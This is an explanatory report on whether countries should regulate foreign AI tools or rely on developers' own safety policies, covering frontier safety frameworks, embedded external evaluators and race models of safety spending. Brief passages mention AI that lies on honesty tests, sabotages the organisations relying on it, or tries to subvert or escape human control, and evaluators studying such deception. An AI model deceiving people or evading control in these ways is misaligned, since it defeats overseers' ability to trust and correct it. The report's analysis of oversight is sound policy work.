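# National regulation of AI tools and reliance on foreign developers' safety policies

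## What separates regulating a foreign AI tool from relying on its developer?

Most AI models in use around the world come from a few companies in the United States and China. A government elsewhere can protect the people who use them by writing and enforcing its own law, or it can rely on the rules that the companies write for themselves and their customers. Many countries do some of each, and a country that has never considered the question relies on the companies by default.

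A fifteen-year-old in a country with no law on chatbots might ask ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, for a crash diet and later for a violent role-play. General law on fraud or child abuse still applies, but no statute covers these requests, so OpenAI decides how its product should answer. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company announced principles for how ChatGPT should treat users aged 13 to 17. Its *Usage policies* (2026) also prohibit using its services to promote unhealthy dieting to minors, or for "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the current wording took effect on 20 November 2026. OpenAI did not need any parliament's approval for that wording, and a user who loses access under these rules can appeal to OpenAI.

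The company's rules can be stricter or looser than local law. OpenAI bans the use of its services for real-money gambling and political campaigning, both of which are lawful in many countries. It also tells users that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements", but the girl's country has none for those rules to supplement.

### Regulatory sovereignty and sovereign AI

Regulatory sovereignty is a country's ability to set and enforce its own rules for AI tools used on its territory, wherever those tools come from. Enforcement matters because a statute adds little if a foreign company can safely ignore it. Sovereign AI is a country's own capacity to build or run AI. Politicians use "AI sovereignty" for both, which causes much confusion. Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* calls the first meaning "control-oriented" and the second "self-sufficient". It gives the example of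 a speech in which Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, told Asian and Pacific governments that American AI exports would give them AI sovereignty. A country can hardly become self-sufficient by importing AI, but it might still dictate the terms on which an imported system operates.

Governments want to build their own AI partly so that they can regulate it. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, lists regulatory autonomy among six motives for sovereign AI, alongside national security and support for local languages. If dominant foreign players set the standards, they may sideline local priorities on transparency or fairness. But building AI domestically is very expensive. Full self-sufficiency would take data, models, specialised chips and data centres, each with its own supply chain. Dale finds that, on a strict reading, arguably only China qualifies. Even the United States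 depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer for its chips and on a Dutch one for the machines that print them, though it has enough influence over both to count as sovereign in practice.

In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) treat sovereign AI as a matter of degree. Their index is a weighted sum of four capacities: data, computing power, control over models, and what they call normative alignment, meaning that systems reflect local languages and values. Control over models depends partly on direct spending and partly on the product of the data and computing terms, so strength in one of those terms adds little if the other is weak.

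Neither kind of sovereignty guarantees the other. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes a growing market in "sovereign" products, including Nvidia data centres in more than 25 countries and localised versions of OpenAI's models. These products can keep data in the country and help with local compliance, but they change the form of dependence on American suppliers without ending it. A ministry that runs an American model in a domestic data centre controls where its data are stored, but the developer has already made most of the choices about how the model behaves. The European Union, by contrast, has placed legal duties on model developers, although no company based there builds the most capable models.

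### Where capabilities come from and where harms occur

A safety policy here means any rule that a developer sets for itself or its users to prevent harm. Usage policies set out what customers may not do with a product. A behaviour specification describes how the model itself should respond. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec and includes the principles for teenagers. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for testing models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and for responding if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company divides the work between these documents.

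A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Frontier models are a subset of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. A school's tutoring app, a bank's help desk and a public chatbot may all run on the same model. "General-purpose AI model" is also a legal category in the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The trained model is called the model layer, and the products and uses built on it are called the application layer. Legal rules can apply to either layer.

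The choice matters because harms occur in applications, but the capabilities behind them come from the underlying model. A developer trains a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, over a vast body of text and other material. This training determines what the model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those abilities. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that whether a model can generate sexual imagery of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, yet the material may appear anywhere the model reaches. They add that an inspector who looks at a single application cannot see the full range of what the underlying model can do. A country that regulates only applications can punish a tutoring company whose app exposes a child to such material, but punishing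 the company does not change what the model can produce.

Capabilities are not entirely fixed in training, since a developer can train a model further or put filters around it. Other people can do the same with an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's permission. The developer then cannot enforce its usage policy by closing a user's account, its main sanction. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by four months on average.

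### Home countries and host countries

A developer's home country is where it is based, and a host country is any other country where people use its tools. Some host countries are also middle powers, a contested term that here means jurisdictions that have no frontier developer but have influence as a market or rule-maker. France and Canada are borderline cases because Mistral AI trains general-purpose models in France and Cohere does so in Canada, but Schwab and colleagues place both developers below the frontier based on estimated training compute.

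Very few countries are home to developers of notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The count uses a hand-picked dataset and isn't exhaustive. The most advanced models come from even fewer countries. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that American developers had built every model at the frontier since 2023, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind.

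Computing power, which is needed to train or run such models at scale, follows the same pattern. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. American companies also run data centres abroad, so location doesn't show who owns the computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. China's position is weaker than its output of models might suggest. One of Huawei's AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

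Use has spread differently. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore used a generative AI product during the period, compared with 31.3% in the United States. Microsoft derives these figures from its own product data, adjusted for market share and internet access, so small differences between countries mean little, but a gap this large is meaningful. Some of the countries with the highest rates of use have governments with no frontier developer to supervise.

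### The case for national law

The first issue is who has the right to decide. OpenAI acknowledges that what it means for a model to be helpful and safe is "the product of inherently value-laden decision-making", and that intelligence alone cannot settle such trade-offs. If these questions are about values, technical skill gives a company in San Francisco no special claim to answer them for Kenya or Chile. Voters in those countries can replace their legislators but not OpenAI's managers. OpenAI invites public comment on the Model Spec and has changed it in response, but its own staff give the final approval.

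Values also differ between societies. Singh and Sengupta point out that advice acceptable in one may be out of place in another, and they ask what democratic legitimacy anyone has to embed a set of values in a model. The same question arises within India, the case they discuss, where the central government controls AI infrastructure and policy while cultural and linguistic matters often fall to the states. A national rule can override local values too, though citizens can contest it through elections and the courts.

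Regulation also differs from a developer's usage policy in how it is enforced. A usage policy binds the user, and the penalty for breaking it is loss of access. By itself, it gives regulators and people harmed by the product nothing to enforce against the company. A statute can authorize fines and orders, and it can compel the disclosure that outsiders need to check a developer's safety claims. That power matters more as developers publish less. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and Stanford HAI finds that the most capable models are now the least transparent.

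The weakness of national regulation is that a government may have the right to command a foreign company but no practical way to make it obey. Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues set out in order to test it, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile even for the European Union, and concludes that middle powers should concentrate on how people and firms deploy AI. His objection applies to national rules on AI models. It leaves considerable room for national law on applications, because the schools, banks and hospitals that use them are within the jurisdiction.

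### The case for relying on the developer

The secrecy that troubles a regulator also means that the developer knows more about the model. Its staff can see how the model behaves in testing and in daily use, and they can alter it. OpenAI reports that dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec and that no single person can keep all the behaviour, training and consequences in mind. A ministry with a handful of specialists and no access to the model would struggle to write a better specification.

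Developers also revise their rules faster than most legislatures could. OpenAI's Model Spec describes the behaviour the company is aiming for up to three months ahead, and the changelog for its usage policies has fourteen entries since February 2021. But a company can loosen its rules just as quickly. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers who build on its models to register their applications, and turned to monitoring instead.

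A single standard also has value, particularly for small countries. The girl in the opening example has protections that her government never had to draft or negotiate. If every government wrote its own rules, developers would face a patchwork, and some might withhold products from small markets rather than comply. Jacob Helberg, the American Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, goes further in a post reproduced in International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Competing Views of Sovereignty*. Helberg pictures forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model, and predicts "synchronized mediocrity". Helberg is criticizing sovereign AI, so the argument barely applies to a country that is happy to import models and only wants to regulate them. Omaar does extend the charge of protectionism to control, but the main example is Britain's preference for computing infrastructure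 on British soil. A rule on what any chatbot may tell a minor, applied equally to foreign and domestic companies, is much harder to describe as protection for local industry.

How much fragmentation would cost depends on what the laws require. If a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, separate national rules are cheap to follow but leave the model unchanged. Rules that require changes to the model cost more to meet country by country, so a company may find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. Scholars call this the Brussels effect when EU rules spread beyond Europe, and Schwab and colleagues report disagreement over whether it will work for AI as it did for data protection.

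A host country that relies on a foreign developer also depends on the developer's home country, which advocates of reliance in Washington tend to leave out. The home country can use export controls to require a licence before goods, software or technology reach foreigners, and American restrictions cut foreign users off from Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026. Asked about that episode, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that Britain was "not in a terrific position" for leverage, with neither frontier language models nor core chips of its own.

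### International rules and the lowest common denominator

A third course is for countries to agree on rules together. In principle, this would combine the authority of governments with the single standard that developers want, and a small country would not have to deal with a large company alone. The standard objection is that such rules end up no stricter than the least willing party will accept. Because states join treaties by consent, any state whose signature the others need can hold out for weaker terms. For frontier AI, the others need the United States and China, which have the most to lose from constraint.

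Leicht doubts that an international instrument could bind an American government that treats control of its domestic AI industry as a strategic imperative. Schwab and colleagues summarise a Chatham House analysis that is nearly as pessimistic. According to that analysis, meaningful coordination is blocked while private firms keep the data on what their models can do and great-power rivalry rules out binding commitments. It will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. On a more hopeful account, voluntary commitments will gradually harden into shared tests and market expectations that work much as regulation does. The objection also depends on an agreed standard replacing stricter national ones. A weak treaty need not reduce protection if it sets a minimum and leaves each country free to demand more.

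## What do developers' safety policies promise, and who can change them?

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, voluntarily promised to publish frontier safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, but many of the others wrote their first in response. Zhipu AI had not published one by the deadline.

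The commitments gave governments a small role. A reader's comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* quotes a passage saying that companies should consider evaluations by independent experts, "their home governments" and other bodies those governments think appropriate. The list does not name host governments. The reader found the wording on outside evaluation "quite soft".

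### From a list of risks to a release

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

Developers first decide which harms their policies cover. Anthropic's policy is limited to catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Neither document would help a health ministry worried about chatbots and eating disorders.

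A capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do before stronger safeguards apply. A model crosses Anthropic's lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Models cross the research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms each year, the overall gain is ninefold. A year at double the rate would bring two years' gains, or roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

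Anthropic revised this definition in July 2026. The company will not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. It reasons that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which a constant pace does not suggest. This reading is defensible, but Anthropic is interpreting a limit on its own conduct.

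The developer then has to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's first policy fixed parts of the method in advance. Since October 2024, the company has relied instead on a reasoned case that a model is far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests can miss new risks or prove too cautious. Such cases depend heavily on judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but admitted that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that outsiders could verify or disprove. xAI did set a numerical limit for honesty in August 2025, but it allowed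 a model to lie in almost half the cases on the chosen test.

If a model crosses a threshold, the company has promised to apply certain safeguards. At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include automated filters on users' questions and the model's answers, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. The policy lists Anthropic's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and the two differ more as the danger grows. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to show that even teams backed by the most powerful states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own commitments at that level are security research projects, comprehensive logs of AI development, systematic testing and published reports. Anthropic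 adds that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI so advanced.

The final step is to decide whether to go ahead. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its case in numbered claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. Anthropic does not publish a risk report with every release, but it promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

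Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on arguing that its models add little to the risks other companies already create. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. Neither process requires approval from a domestic or foreign regulator.

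### When a competitor takes the risk first

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. But *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that the company had reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

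A careless release by another company, perhaps in a third country, could therefore weaken ChatGPT's safeguards for a host country's citizens. The host government would learn of the change from a public announcement and would have no say in it.

The revision also dropped an earlier rule against releasing any model that presented more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) found experts divided, with some praising the clearer risk categories and greater attention to newer threats. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

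Other developers have also tied their promises to what competitors do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its framework of the same month, Meta considered whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability that people could already get elsewhere might not count. Meta did promise to stop development if it found a critical risk that it could not reduce.

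Anthropic has changed its position on pausing more than any other part of its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version of September 2023 required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic describes that earlier promise as applying regardless of what other developers did.

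Anthropic abandoned the unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It explained that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the current version, Anthropic commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it must delay until its own are at least as good.

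These commitments do not cover the case that probably worries a host country most, in which a competitor with poor safeguards is close behind. Anthropic would then be free to continue, though it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The argument for the change has some force for a host country too, which gains little if a cautious developer stops and its citizens move to a less cautious one. But to rely on the new promise, a regulator has to know something about the competition between developers, which the old promise did not require.

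Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and calls a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A voluntary pause can protect people in every country where they use the company's models, but the company can end it without asking any of them.

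### Who can revise the text

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its safety policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version, with a record of what changed, on or before the date it takes effect, so a foreign government might get no advance notice.

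Some of the revisions have strengthened outside scrutiny. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request external reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July, it committed to disclosing when it removes material from a public report. The same revision narrowed access inside the company. Anthropic used to promise the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now promises it to at least 200 employees, and the rest receive a version with minimal cuts.

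In October 2024, Anthropic publicly listed several ways it had fallen short of its first safety policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design tests in one area around a required safety margin. These lapses do not sound dangerous, but Anthropic responded partly by relaxing the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and removed the fixed margin. It had reasons for both changes, including a concern that rushing made the tests worse. A regulator might have accepted those reasons, but Anthropic did not need a regulator's approval.

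### Usage policies, model behaviour and local law

Frameworks deal with catastrophes, but the rules that matter for most users are in usage policies and behaviour specifications. OpenAI also sets its own rules for when it tells the police about a user. Its usage policy leaves compliance with local law largely to the customer, and its general bans, such as the one on gambling, apply even in countries where the banned activity is legal.

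Behaviour specifications give host governments no special role either. OpenAI's Model Spec gives OpenAI's rules the most authority, followed by the instructions of the business that built the product and then the user's. Anthropic's equivalent, its constitution, also distinguishes between the company, the businesses that build on its models and the users. As a customer, an education ministry that buys a tutoring system can adapt the system's language and manner, but it cannot change the developer's rules by instructing the model.

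Developers respond to legislation, but mostly in documents separate from their safety policies. Anthropic keeps its catastrophic-risk policy apart from the documents that show how it complies with particular laws, such as California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, and named the California law and the European Union's Code of Practice. Both jurisdictions had already set out in writing what they wanted from developers. Anthropic favours national regulation of frontier developers in principle, but wants countries to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom.

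### Who can enforce a broken promise

Anthropic does most of the enforcement of its safety policy internally. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board receives quarterly updates on those reports. If a report proves correct and involves a serious safety risk, the company must tell the board but can choose whether to tell the public. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

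Many countries prohibit companies from misleading their customers, so consumer-protection authorities might be able to act if a company falsely claimed to have tested a product. The frameworks are harder to enforce this way because much of their wording commits the company only to aim, expect or consider. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a company broke a promise it had openly reserved the right to revise.

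Investors may soon have more power than users abroad. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market in November 2026, and cites a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its scaling policy. Shareholders in a listed company can generally sue if misleading statements cause a fall in the share price, but a person in another country harmed by the company's model would gain nothing directly from such a claim.

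Legislation can make a voluntary promise legally binding. GovAI says frameworks like Anthropic's provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Only California's attorney general can bring such a case, so a foreign ministry would have to persuade that official to act. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate documents, so the law may not cover a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

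### The outside assessors of autumn 2026

Two developers began to admit independent assessors to their offices in autumn 2026. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with external auditors or evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

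METR has six people at Anthropic. The company cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). It used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that the evidence could help other developers move faster. A government would therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

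Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic at all. A month before the team's arrival was announced, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it. He also questioned METR's independence, citing its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's scaling policy sets a stricter standard for formal reviewers of its risk reports, who must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. However, the policy requires such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits important information.

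OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September, it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their tasks and freedom to publish vary:

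| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control | Two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Goodfire | Examines the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Will publish findings as the work progresses |
| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
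| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Controls its report, but cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |

In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and if it refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

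Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors could see the company's internal messages and only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors and that it acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

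None of these assessors answers to a host government. The companies chose them and agreed the terms with them. Transluce explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment from OpenAI, but that OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive the complete findings, while regulators in Kenya or Chile will get the public version.

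## Does competition make developers spend too little on safety?

A developer might spend too little on safety for two reasons. Most of the harm from a serious failure would fall on people outside the company, so the company has less to lose than the public does. The developer may also have rivals close behind, and could lose its lead by spending months on safety. The first reason would apply even to a monopolist. *National Governance*, a textbook chapter on AI regulation, gives both as reasons not to let companies regulate themselves.

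### Harm that the developer does not pay for

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. The figures below are invented to illustrate how an externality affects spending.

Suppose a model's failure would cause harm, H, worth $10,000 million. If the developer spends nothing on safety, the failure has a probability, p₀, of 10%. Spending x million dollars lowers that probability to p₀e^(−kx), where k measures how well the money works. At k = 0.05, each $14 million or so halves the remaining risk. The developer bears only a share, α, of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. It chooses x to minimise its total cost:

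x + αHp₀e^(−kx)

The first term is the safety bill and the second is the harm the developer expects to pay for. More safety is worth buying until an extra dollar saves only a dollar of that expected harm. This happens when kαHp₀e^(−kx) = 1, which gives:

x = ln(kαHp₀)/k

| Share of harm the developer bears (α) | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Expected harm to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $78m | 0.2% | $20m |
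| 28% | $53m | 0.7% | $71m |
| 10% | $32m | 2% | $200m |
| 2% or less | nothing | 10% | $1,000m |

A developer that bears a tenth of the harm spends $46 million less on safety than one that bears all of it, and expected harm rises by $180 million. This can happen without anyone at the company being reckless. Even a developer that bore all of the harm would accept a small risk, because at some point extra safety costs more than the harm it prevents.

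A host country can raise α, the share of the harm the developer bears, by making the developer liable. Suppose one country would suffer a fifth of the harm and makes the developer pay for all of that fifth, while the developer still bears a tenth of the harm elsewhere. The developer's overall share rises to 28% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), and its spending rises from $32 million to $53 million. If it spends the money on the model itself, people in every other country benefit too, even if their governments did nothing. But full liability in a country that would suffer only 1% of the harm adds less than $2 million to the developer's spending.

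Liability also motivates a developer only to the extent that it expects to pay. If the company in this example expects to escape three-quarters of the extra liability, its safety spending reaches only about $40 million. A company also cannot pay more than it has. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That would cover the $10 billion failure in this example, but not a catastrophe costing trillions.

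### A race in which safety costs speed

Much of the later theory builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

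A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters. When μ is high, a team gains little by skimping on precautions, but when μ is low, skimping can determine who wins.

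Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. In their simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so:

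s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

More rivals make the race more dangerous. The penalty for carelessness matters to a team only if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't, but the advantage it gets from skimping on safety is the same however many rivals it has.

The same paper has formulas for races in which teams know more. Setting μ at 2 gives the following probabilities of disaster, which again are illustrations and not forecasts:

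| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities can add to the danger. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when that capability is low. When everyone's capability is public, even a highly capable leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close behind. The leader's safety level, s, is its chance of avoiding disaster, and Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be roughly its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the level of enmity between them. The runner-up therefore has no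 reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a gap of 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster.

The pattern has exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team seldom wins against many others. If capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

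These results give some support to Anthropic's decision to cut evidence from METR's report that could have helped other developers move faster. However, the harmful knowledge in the model is about capabilities, so the results don't support hiding how well a company's safeguards work. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

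### Would a large enough danger stop the race?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the Armstrong model hurts every team equally. The teams cut corners even though they would suffer too. A law that made the responsible team pay more than the others would weaken the incentive to cut corners, so liability can help with a race as well as with an externality.

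*To regulate or not* (2019) instead assumes that only the careless developer bears the risk. Development takes multiple rounds. Careful developers pay for precautions and move at normal speed, while careless ones skip the precautions and move faster. The outcome depends on how many rounds remain before the goal. The Armstrong model leaves this number out because it treats the race as a single choice.

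*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a terrible risk may not make competitors slow down. Companies normally delay an irreversible investment when a mistake would be very expensive, but if the winner gains a large advantage, the prospect of coming second makes waiting less attractive. In the paper's model, the players end up deploying as if the risk did not exist, however large the catastrophe.

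Supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this premise, arguing that supporters may overestimate the rewards of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium on superintelligence.

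Much of this disagreement is about how much a company gains by being the first to build a very powerful AI. If being first brings a lasting advantage, even a company worried about the risks has a reason to hurry. Being first is worth much less if the company is likely to lose control of the AI. Equations can't settle which of these is true, and companies may act on the belief that suits them.

### Does the market reward caution?

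The usual reply to the race models is that they leave out the benefits of being careful. A developer known for safety may attract better staff and more customers, lose fewer lawsuits and pay less for insurance. In the externality example, all of these effects would raise the share of the harm that the developer bears. Some evidence supports this reply, but it is uneven.

The most specific example comes from recruitment. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few did so, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and that this sometimes works with customers and the media too. He calls the process a "Race to the Top", but concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The "Race to the Top" works best for the leading company,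 but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

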